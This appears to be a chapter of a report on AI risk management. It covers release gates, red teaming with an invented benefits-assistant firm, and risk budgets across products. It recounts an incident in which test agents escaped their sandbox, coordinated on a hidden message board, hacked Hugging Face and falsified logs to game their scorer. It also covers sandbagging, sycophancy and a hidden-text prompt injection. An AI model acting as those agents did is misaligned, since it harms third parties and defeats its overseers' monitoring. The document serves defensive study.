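At each gate, people can use only the evidence available when they decide. The table shows what they typically know, what they don't yet know, and what could change their minds later.

| Decision | Evidence available | Evidence still missing | How to reverse it |
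|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a new model | Results from earlier models, forecasts | Anything about the new model itself | Cancel the plan |
| Continue to a larger scale | Tests of the smaller version | Abilities that appear only at the larger scale | Stop, and lose the money spent so far |
| Let staff or test agents use the model | Short tests in isolation | Behaviour over long tasks, with real tools and beside other agents | Stop the runs and find out what they reached |
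| Admit a few customers | Internal use and red teaming | Rare failures and determined misuse | End their access |
| Open it to everyone | Records from the first customers | Rare failures and slow harms | Withdraw it and disrupt many businesses |
| Publish the weights | All of the above | What people will build after removing the safeguards | Impossible |
| Update a live product | Comparison with the current version | Effects of weeks of ordinary use | Restore the old version |
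| Retire the model | Usage records | Dependencies that nobody wrote down | Bring it back, if the company kept it |

Staged release is a poor way to find rare problems, though it works well for common ones. In the earlier illustration, the pharmacy chain's assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations and has two million conversations a year. If the chain first offers it to 5% of customers for a month, they will hold about 8,300 conversations, and there is a 92% chance that none will contain a dangerous answer. For a 95% chance of at least one occurring, the chain needs about 300,000 conversations, or eight weeks of full operation, and somebody still has to recognise the answer as dangerous.

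No system would pass a gate that required proof of safety against such an error. Reviewers can instead record which failures they have not ruled out and make sure that monitoring covers them. They should also allow for misleading test results. Barrett and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities.

#### Which changes should reopen an assessment?

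An approval covers only the conditions that people assumed when they gave it. Barrett and colleagues adopt a recommendation from NIST's Generative AI Profile that organisations review a product's safeguards, and their original reasons for judging it safe, when it operates in new circumstances. This is practical only if somebody wrote those reasons down. The pharmacy chain might have approved its assistant assuming that its users would be adults, that it had no access to prescription records and that it ran on a particular version of the model. If any of these assumptions stops being true, the approval no longer covers the assistant.

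A recommendation should nearly always be reviewed after changes such as a new or retrained model, new instructions, new tools or data, a new group of users or a much longer running time. It may also need review after an incident, a near miss or an outside development, such as someone publishing a scaffold that makes the same model far more capable. Cosmetic changes, such as a new colour for the chat window, can go ahead without a review.

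Removing a control also belongs on the list. It is easy to overlook because people often do it briefly and for a good reason, such as a test, and may not think of it as a change to the product.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Customers could already use one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Between 8 and 13 July, agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

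No one told OpenAI's agents to breach Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to get a passing score, and its customers' data was not affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

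#### Problems that began in training

The research model's behaviour had developed before the test. When OpenAI reviewed its training records for a technical report, it found that the model's predecessors in one training run had probed their surroundings for shortcuts more and more often. Some attempts earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score.

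The design of the test made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. ExploitGym estimates that an even larger share of the target programs, between 30% and 40%, can't be attacked through the specified flaw. One possible explanation for the gap is that OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent obtained it, so some "solved" tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly.

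#### Warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI had three chances to intervene before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared service as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken control of it.

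The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise another alert until 19 July.

On 5 and 6 July the team reassessed the software but not the models. It had good evidence that it had closed the known routes out, but no evidence that the agents would stop looking for others. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but the research model had been in training while the board existed, and the rebuild couldn't remove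 what the model had learned.

OpenAI judged its own conduct slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter public account that they "should" have.

#### Safeguards that customers had and testers did not

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. But the July tests also lacked other protections. Customers' products came with instructions telling the model to stay within bounds, and OpenAI offered customers "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal programming work, but it did not run these monitors on the July tests.

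After the incident, OpenAI tested the missing protections. The models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's products. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. The reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident.

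OpenAI ran all these tests itself, after the fact, and described part of the work as preliminary. It tested the monitors in use in August, which it had already improved at spotting this kind of behaviour. Its finding about the classifiers is also weaker than it sounds. ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks, so a classifier that flags dangerous hacking would flag an agent that was doing what the testers wanted. The results for auto-review and the monitors are better evidence, since both can in principle tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

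OpenAI had therefore built its strongest protections around the products that customers could reach, and left a gap in protection around a model that only its own staff could use. The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues covers such research models, but it largely leaves ordinary computer infrastructure, through which the agents escaped, to other guidance. Europe's reporting rules may have a similar gap, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that they may not cover the unreleased model.

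#### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

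The agents also recruited one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. In their written reasoning, agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and wrong, then carried on because it would help the group, though a few refused. Vaid's experiments on cheating in teams found a similar pattern with much simpler tasks.

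METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents that were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

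METR's investigation has serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they studied. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a study of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the start as 26 June, but nearly everything it read dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May warning, OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. METR therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but readers have to rely on OpenAI to learn why the company didn't stop them.

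The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no sign that the AI agents doing the reading had lied but could not rule it out. The investigators also couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

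METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, and METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Even so, outsiders learned far more than they did about Grok's antisemitic posts, for which xAI's own account is almost the only source.

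#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this part of training, a model earns rewards for good results. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found signs that Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the incident, might be dangerously good at hacking.

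The main change is that monitoring now extends to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, monitoring covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company is also placing risky test runs behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let an agent escape.

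OpenAI also changed its response to alarms. If the monitors detect a probable breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the staff on call let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

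OpenAI now gives more weight in training to how a model completed a task. Its graders reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. The company also plans to test for misbehaviour throughout a model's life, including in models it will never release, and to set thresholds for halting a training run.

Some early evidence points to improvement. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy targets that an agent could attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI has dealt with the behaviour it knew about, but weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, two days after publishing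 the technical report.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

The Hugging Face incident happened at a stage where OpenAI had left out some of its usual protections. Fifteen months earlier, an OpenAI update had gone wrong despite passing the planned checks. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger or doubts, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

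OpenAI explained the failure in early May. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had weakened the part of training that limited flattery. Before release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, so it relied on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

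More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. People tend to approve of a chatbot that agrees with them, so a trial that measured approval would favour a flattering model for the same reason the training had. The best evidence before the launch was the unease of a few experts, but it did not stop the launch because nobody had quantified it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without a precise measurement. At the pharmacy chain, a similar rule would allow an experienced pharmacist to delay a release because the assistant sounds overconfident.

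The rollback worked well. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version, so it could replace the new one for everybody in about a day. It could not have done that with weights that people had downloaded. It also could not withdraw the advice that people had already received, and some of them may have acted on it.

### Testing a model with its controls removed

A developer that tests a model only with all its safeguards on won't learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after getting around the safeguards, and may then choose protections that are too weak. But switching the safeguards off makes the test more dangerous. Better testing can raise the danger further. Goemans and colleagues want developers to find out what somebody with a large budget could get from a model, which means allowing it more time and computing power. OpenAI did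 this with ExploitGym, and the agents that reasoned for longest were the most likely to join the message board.

Capability testing conflicts with only some safety controls. If a model refuses to write attack code, or a classifier blocks the code, the score will understate what the model can do, so the tester has to remove the refusals and the classifier. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't affect the score unless somebody stops the run. Strong isolation doesn't affect it either, if the task doesn't need the internet. OpenAI ran the safeguards in an observation-only mode for its decoy test, which suggests that it could have used this kind of supervision in July without distorting the results.

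Instructions to stay within bounds are a harder case because they might make a model more cautious about legitimate parts of the task and so lower its score. A developer could run the test with the instructions first, and remove them only if it also needs the result without them.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Agents in the July tests tried to disguise their records to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors use, but METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The two organisations may be describing different records, but a developer would be unwise to rely on monitors alone.

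If a team removes a control for a test, it should put other safeguards in its place. It can approve the removal at a decision gate and set a date for restoring the control. It can limit the agents to the shared services and passwords the task requires, and add independent layers of isolation. It can also remove impossible tasks, or let agents report them without penalty. Someone should watch the run as it happens and have the authority to end it without first proving that the agents have done harm.

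How much of this protection a team needs depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. The pharmacy chain may want to switch off its overdose filter for an afternoon to see what the model would say without it. Because the assistant can only write answers in a chat window, a separate copy with invented patients is probably enough protection, as long as someone checks that the filter is back on before customers use the assistant. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could write and run their own code, and there were tens of thousands of them.

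## What does one recommendation look like at every level and stage?

When the pharmacy chain switches off its overdose filter to see what the model outputs without it, it is doing a small amount of red teaming, also called adversarial testing. Most guidance on AI risk recommends some version of "test the AI adversarially and act on what you find".

Larkfield, an invented firm, illustrates how a company might follow this advice. It has 60 staff and sells software to councils and charities. Its main product is an assistant that tells people which welfare benefits they may be able to claim. Users can type questions or upload a letter from the benefits office, and the assistant can look up official guidance and book an appointment with a human adviser. A wrong answer could lead someone to miss out on a benefit they qualify for, or to claim one they don't and later have to pay the money back.

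Larkfield has six other products: a form-filling helper, a tool that summarises case files, a housing-repairs chatbot, a letter translator, a tool that takes notes on phone calls, and a search tool for its own staff. All seven products run on the same general-purpose model, which Larkfield rents from its supplier, a large AI company.

### How adversarial testing works

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what they could reach. They try to cause the harm themselves, record exactly what they did, and repeat it to see how reliably it works. They pass the results to the people who can fix the problem and attack again after the fix.

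*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft red-teams generative AI. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the paper covers 80 operations since 2021, and 24% of the items tested were models. The rest were apps, features, plugins and copilots (assistants built into other software).

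Microsoft's testers consider both deliberate and accidental harm. At Larkfield, testers should play a swindler who tries to make the assistant send claimants to a company that charges for free forms. They should also play a father who forgets to mention that his partner moved in last month, and so might get advice meant for a single parent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that real attackers tend to use handwritten prompts and ordinary security holes, and have little need for advanced mathematics. In one operation, testers got past a model's refusals by putting the request inside a picture. In another, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, which no test of the model would have revealed.

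Adversarial testers look for failures that nobody has thought to include in a benchmark, which scores a model or product on a fixed set of questions. Their results show that a failure is possible but usually not how common it is. Microsoft therefore describes red teaming as a first step, after which other teams measure and manage the risks. When testers find no failures, the result is particularly hard to interpret, because they may just have had too little time or skill.

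In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases and research and questioned what the term "red-teaming" covers. They accepted that it can be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", a visible precaution that protects nobody. *Organization Matters* (2025) recommends that organisations set goals, use realistic threat models and agree on follow-up actions such as reporting and repair. Without the follow-up, Larkfield would have a list of weaknesses, but its assistant would be no safer.

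### What the supplier tests

The supplier tests what the model could do, whoever uses it. NIST suggests that, before development starts, developers of highly capable models write a test plan and a response policy that cover weapons and hacking.

Barrett and colleagues list the main subjects for these tests: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and harms to society such as discrimination. They want testers to start with an early version of the model, before the developer fine-tunes it to behave well, and then repeat the tests on the final version. The early tests reveal abilities that fine-tuning may only hide, and the later ones can catch problems that it introduced. They also want the supplier to account for tools that customers may add.

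Such tests take a lot of skilled work. Barrett and colleagues quote an Anthropic guideline that subject experts and language model experts need to spend more than 100 hours working together on a single domain. They also warn that a shallow test can give false assurance.

If the supplier's experts find that the model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the supplier can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or delay the release. Fixing the problem may take several rounds. Microsoft developed its small Phi-3 models through what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "break-fix" cycle, in which the red team attacked, the developers adjusted the training, and the red team attacked again.

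Larkfield takes no part in any of this. It receives the finished model and a system card, the supplier's published account of its tests.

### Testing the benefits assistant

Larkfield can start before it has written any code. NIST suggests adversarial role-playing, which at this stage might mean an afternoon with two benefits advisers and a security specialist. One asks what happens if a letter is forged, and another points out that people often photograph the wrong page. The product manager decides that the assistant may book appointments but not cancel them, and that it will never tell users they definitely don't qualify.

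Once a working version exists, the testers need the whole product. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) argues that tests of such applications have to cover document search and tool use as well as the conversation. When a claimant uploads a letter, Larkfield's software extracts the text, searches for relevant guidance, passes both to the model with Larkfield's instructions, filters the answer and may open the booking system. Even if the model works perfectly, the search might return last year's payment rates, or the booking system might show somebody else's appointment.

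One of Larkfield's testers tries an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI will read. In white text on a white page of a letter, she adds an instruction to recommend a paid claims service. A claimant who received this letter from a swindler would not see the instruction. In 200 attempts, the assistant recommends the service 14 times, or 7%.

She needed many attempts because the same input may not always produce the same output, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes. A single attempt would have had a 93% chance of missing the flaw, and 20 attempts a 23% chance. After the developers change the software, she tries another 200 times and the attack never works. Larkfield can then be 95% confident only that this wording succeeds less than about 1.5% of the time, and a swindler would try other wordings.

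Benefits advisers then test the assistant by posing as ordinary users. They leave out facts, misremember dates and ask about unusual households. One writes that he hasn't eaten since Tuesday, to check that the assistant doesn't just reply with correct information about payment dates. Microsoft has run similar tests of how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that such tests need people with emotional intelligence and knowledge of the subject, though software can generate and send many more attacks than people can.

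Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to find out first what the model can do and where people will use it, because some attacks aren't worth trying. For example, a large model may follow a harmful request written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and numbers, while a small model may not understand the code.

The UK government has done this kind of testing on GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British public services, including benefits. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that its staff combined automated tests with expert reviews of conversations, and ran adversarial tests with the AI Security Institute, a government body.

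According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, assessed accuracy rose from 76% to 90% before the service launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. *The Times* then reported concerns about its answers, including one on tax-free childcare. If the test questions were typical, 90% accuracy would mean that about 2,600 of 26,000 answers were inaccurate. Resistance to attackers wouldn't reduce that number, so Larkfield needs the forgetful father as well as the swindler.

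### Rules for all seven products

The hidden-text attack worked on the benefits assistant, but its product manager has no authority over the other six teams and may not know how their software works. Larkfield's directors have therefore set four rules:

- Every product that the public uses, or that reads material from outside the firm, must pass an adversarial test before release and every three months afterwards.
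- Nobody may test a product they helped to build.
- The head of quality can block any release, and only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing.
- Testers must enter a serious flaw in a shared log within one working day. Each product manager then has five days to show whether the same attack works on their product.

The details are invented, but most of the ideas come from NIST. NIST recommends setting minimum thresholds for approving a release, using testers who weren't directly involved in developing the model, and sharing the results with whoever can approve the release. Larger firms often separate building, checking and auditing more formally, in an arrangement called the three lines of defence.

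To apply the fourth rule, Larkfield needs an inventory of its products. NIST suggests listing each product's underlying model and version, but for the hidden-text attack Larkfield also needs to know what each product reads. The form-filling helper, the case-file summariser and the translator all accept letters. The other three are exposed in less obvious ways. A tenant can send the repairs chatbot a photograph with writing in it, a caller can read an instruction aloud to the note-taker, and the staff search tool can open letters that claimants uploaded months ago.

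Under the same attack, the translator only translates the hidden sentence, which makes it visible, but the case-file summariser follows an instruction to leave out an appeal deadline. The omission is worse than the original flaw, because a caseworker may rely on the summary and never open the letter. The head of quality suspends the summariser that afternoon and leaves the translator running.

The shared upload software now removes invisible text, and this one fix protects the four products that accept letters. It doesn't protect products that take photographs or phone calls, so the teams behind those need their own fixes. Larkfield also tells the supplier about the weakness, since other customers probably have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues recommend this step when a downstream developer finds a weakness in a model.

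The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) similarly encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. Those teams can then decide which risks most need further work.

### After release

Four months after launch, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, so Larkfield has to test the assistant again. It has kept every successful attack, and its testers run them all on the new version before the switch. They also look for new attacks, since a more capable model may understand requests that the old one couldn't.

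The grading needs checking too. Larkfield uses another AI model to grade thousands of answers, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* warns that such graders can change when their provider updates them. A higher score might mean that the assistant has improved or that the grader has become more lenient. Larkfield's advisers therefore grade a sample by hand each time, including some answers from the assistant's previous version.

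No amount of testing will make the assistant completely secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest aiming instead to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. A swindler who earns £40 from each misled claimant won't spend weeks on a new attack that reaches only three people, but he might if it reached thousands. Larkfield therefore has to test the assistant harder as more people use it, even if the software never changes.

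When Larkfield retires the assistant, the testers try to get back in using old links and passwords. They also search for leftover copies of claimants' letters and check whether the form-filling helper still sends users to the closed service. NIST lists data leaks and dependencies as considerations at this stage. It also mentions users' emotional attachment, which is probably a minor concern for a benefits assistant. If Larkfield let the web address lapse, the swindler could buy it and deceive visitors directly, without using hidden text.

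The table follows the recommendation through five stages. The model rows describe the supplier's work, and the others describe Larkfield's.

| Stage and level | Question | Evidence | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: model | Which dangerous abilities might it have? | Results from earlier models | Whether to train it, and which results would stop the work | Supplier's leadership |
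| Design: product | How might people misuse or misunderstand it? | Notes from role-playing | Which features to leave out | Product manager |
| Design: organisation | Which products need testing, and by whom? | Inventory of products and what they read | Testing rules and budget | Directors |
| Testing: model | What could it help an attacker do? | Expert tests of early and final versions | What to retrain or filter | Supplier's safety team |
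| Testing: product | Can letters, tools or ordinary questions lead to harm? | Successful attacks and how often they work | What to fix first | Product manager |
| Testing: organisation | Does the same attack work elsewhere? | Test results from the other six teams | Which products to repair or suspend | Head of quality |
| Release: model | Are the safeguards strong enough for customers? | Final results, including remaining weaknesses | Release, restrict or delay | Supplier's release committee |
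| Release: product | Did the repairs work? | Repeated attacks on the finished version | Whether to request approval | Product manager |
| Release: organisation | Did independent testers complete the required work? | Test record and list of open flaws | Approve or block | Head of quality |
| Operation: model | Have customers or attackers found new weaknesses? | Misuse monitoring and customers' reports | Repair, restrict or withdraw | Supplier's safety team |
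| Operation: product | Do old attacks work on the new version? | Repeated attacks and users' complaints | Switch versions, wait or turn off uploads | Product manager |
| Operation: organisation | Do teams fix what testers find? | Share of flaws fixed on time | Add money or close a product | Directors |
| Retirement: model | Can anyone still reach it? | Attempts to use old access | When to end support | Supplier's operations team |
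| Retirement: product | Can anyone still reach claimants' letters? | Attempts with old links and passwords | Whether the shutdown is complete | Product manager |
| Retirement: organisation | What still depends on it? | Inventory and tests of connected products | What to disconnect, and which attacks to keep for its successor | Head of quality |

### Mistaking the supplier's report for proof

A council considering buying the assistant asks whether Larkfield has tested it adversarially. The sales manager sends the supplier's system card, which describes hundreds of hours of expert work. The card may be accurate and informative about the model, but the supplier's experts never saw Larkfield's instructions, the booking system or a letter with white text, so the council learns almost nothing about the assistant from it.

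This mistake is easy to make because so much testing covers models rather than the applications built on them. To address that gap, AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), from Singapore, matched 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. It points out that connecting a model to existing data and systems creates more places where something can fail. NIST likewise advises organisations to reassess a third-party model when they use it for something the original tests didn't cover.

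Larkfield can still use the system card to choose between suppliers and to decide where its own testers should spend their time. If the supplier tested the model's refusals thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Bengali, and many of the assistant's users write in Bengali, the testers can start with refusals in Bengali. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise the current focus on models, but they propose testing the wider system in addition to the model.

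### Asking a small firm for frontier-scale tests

Another council makes the opposite mistake. Its draft contract requires Larkfield to test for every dangerous capability on the supplier's list, from weapons to self-replication. At 100 hours for each of five subjects, this would take one person more than 14 weeks, if Larkfield could find someone with expertise in all five. The work would mostly repeat the supplier's, and Larkfield couldn't retrain the model if it found anything. NIST says that not every action in its profile applies to everyone, and that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers.

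A more suitable starting point is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator. IMDA drew on tests by more than 30 companies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the kit focuses on four common risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to attack the application. Larkfield would add risks specific to benefits, such as missed deadlines and out-of-date payment rates. It could have two benefits advisers and a security tester attack the assistant for a week, which would take about 100 hours of work.

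The council's demand would be more reasonable if Larkfield fine-tuned the model in a way that might weaken its safeguards, or gave it powerful new abilities, such as tools for finding flaws in other people's software. Larkfield would then need specialist help, however few staff it had. Small firms also still need to test thoroughly for ordinary harms. If 200,000 people rely on the benefits assistant, it needs far more testing than a multinational's chatbot for the canteen menu.

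## How can an organisation's overall risk limit be divided among its products?

Larkfield's directors have decided who must test each product and how often, but not how much serious failure they would accept. The head of quality can block a release, but she has no agreed standard for deciding when to. Suppose a larger software company buys Larkfield and now has forty AI products, and its board announces a "low appetite for harm to vulnerable people". Every product team could agree with that statement and carry on as before, because no test result could show that a product had breached it.

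### From a general statement to a measurable limit

To make the statement measurable, the board has to choose an event, a period and a number. It might define a severe failure as a fault in one product that deprives at least 100 people of a payment they were due, and count failures by the year. The number is a limit on residual risk, and no formula can determine it. The board should be wary of setting it too high, since the claimants would bear most of the harm while the company kept the profit. Suppose the board settles on a 1% chance per year of at least one severe failure anywhere in the company.

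For smaller and more common harms, the board can limit the expected number per year instead of the chance that any occur. With forty products and millions of conversations, somebody will certainly get a wrong appeal deadline, so a limit on the chance of it happening at all would be useless. The board might accept 400 wrong deadlines a year and allot 50 of them to the benefits assistant. If the assistant handles 500,000 conversations a year, its team has to keep the error rate below one in 10,000. About 30,000 realistic test conversations without a wrong deadline would give the team 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit. The board can also add up the expected numbers for different products in the same way whether or not the products fail for related reasons.

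### Dividing a 1% limit among forty products

Rare events are less straightforward. Suppose each of the forty products has a 1% chance of a severe failure in a year, and each team reports that it is within the board's limit. Suppose also that the products fail independently, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each product then has a 99% chance of getting through the year. The chance that all forty do is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one severe failure. For n products that each have a yearly chance p of failing, the formula is:

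chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To find what each product may have if the company's total limit is L, the board turns the formula round:

limit for each product = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n)

If failures are independent, a total limit of 1% per year across forty products allows each about 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. Dividing 1% by forty gives almost the same answer, and it keeps the company within its limit even if failures are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances.

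Equal shares are only a starting point, because a search tool for the company's own staff can probably meet a strict limit easily, while a product that advises claimants may never meet it. The board could hold thirty low-consequence products to 0.005% each and allow the other ten 0.085% each, keeping the total at 1%. It would be sensible to keep part of the limit in reserve for new products, because adding ten at 0.025% each would raise the total to 1.25%. The board also has to assign shares to uses rather than pieces of software, or a team could double its allowance by splitting its product in two.

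A limit this low is very hard to verify. If any of the benefits assistant's 500,000 yearly conversations could set off a severe failure, a limit of 0.025% a year allows one such failure in two billion conversations. Testers would need about six billion conversations without a severe failure to be 95% confident that the assistant meets the limit, which is 12,000 years of normal use. Experience can still show that a team has exceeded its limit. If the assistant fails severely in its first year, the board should usually conclude that the estimate was wrong, rather than that a one-in-4,000 event has happened.

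### What changes when the products share a model

All forty products run on one general-purpose model, as Larkfield's seven did, so a faulty new version could break them all on the same day. Suppose half of each product's original 1% risk comes from such a shared fault. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor.

The calculation needs a few assumptions. In any year the shared fault either occurs or doesn't, and if it occurs, all forty products fail. Each product can also fail for reasons of its own, and these are independent of one another and of the shared fault. If s is the chance of the shared fault and q is each product's own chance of failing, then:

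chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^n

chance that all fail = s + (1 − s)q^n

Here s is 0.5% and q is slightly more than 0.5%, so each product's chance of failing is still 1%. The chance of at least one failure falls from 33% with independent products to about 19%, but the chance that all forty fail in the same year rises from 10⁻⁸⁰ to 0.5%.

| Part of each product's 1% risk that is shared | At least one fails | Five or more fail | All forty fail |
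|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.005% | Practically nil |
| A tenth | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half | 19% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 0.4 a year in every row, so the average doesn't show any difference between them. A board that looked only at the chance of at least one failure would wrongly conclude that moving every product onto one model had made the company safer. If the company has enough advisers to cope with four failed products but not five, going from no shared risk to half shared risk makes an unmanageable year about a hundred times more likely.

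The company therefore needs a separate limit on failures that hit many products together. If the board sets this at 0.1% a year, that leaves 0.9% from the overall 1% for faults in individual products, or about 0.023% each. A single product's total chance of failing is then about 0.12%, nearly five times the 0.025% it had before. The company still meets its 1% limit because the shared fault counts only once in its total. But a claimant who uses only the benefits assistant faces a 0.12% risk, so the board may also want a maximum for individual products.

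The company rents its model and can't repair it, but the company can make a fault less likely to affect all its products at once. It could move ten products at a time to a new version and keep the old version ready. It could also run its most important products on another supplier's model. Using a second supplier would help less than the formula suggests if the two suppliers trained on similar data and their models tend to make the same mistakes.

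In practice nobody will know that the shared part is exactly half. Larkfield's rule that each team must try its colleagues' successful attacks gives some evidence of its size, since it shows how often a weakness in one product exists in others. The formula is also too simple, because the hidden-text attack harmed some products on the shared model and not others. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, which links failures in products that have no component in common.

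### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft designers divide risk in a very similar way. The most serious class of failure in an airliner's systems, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes where the figure came from in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers.

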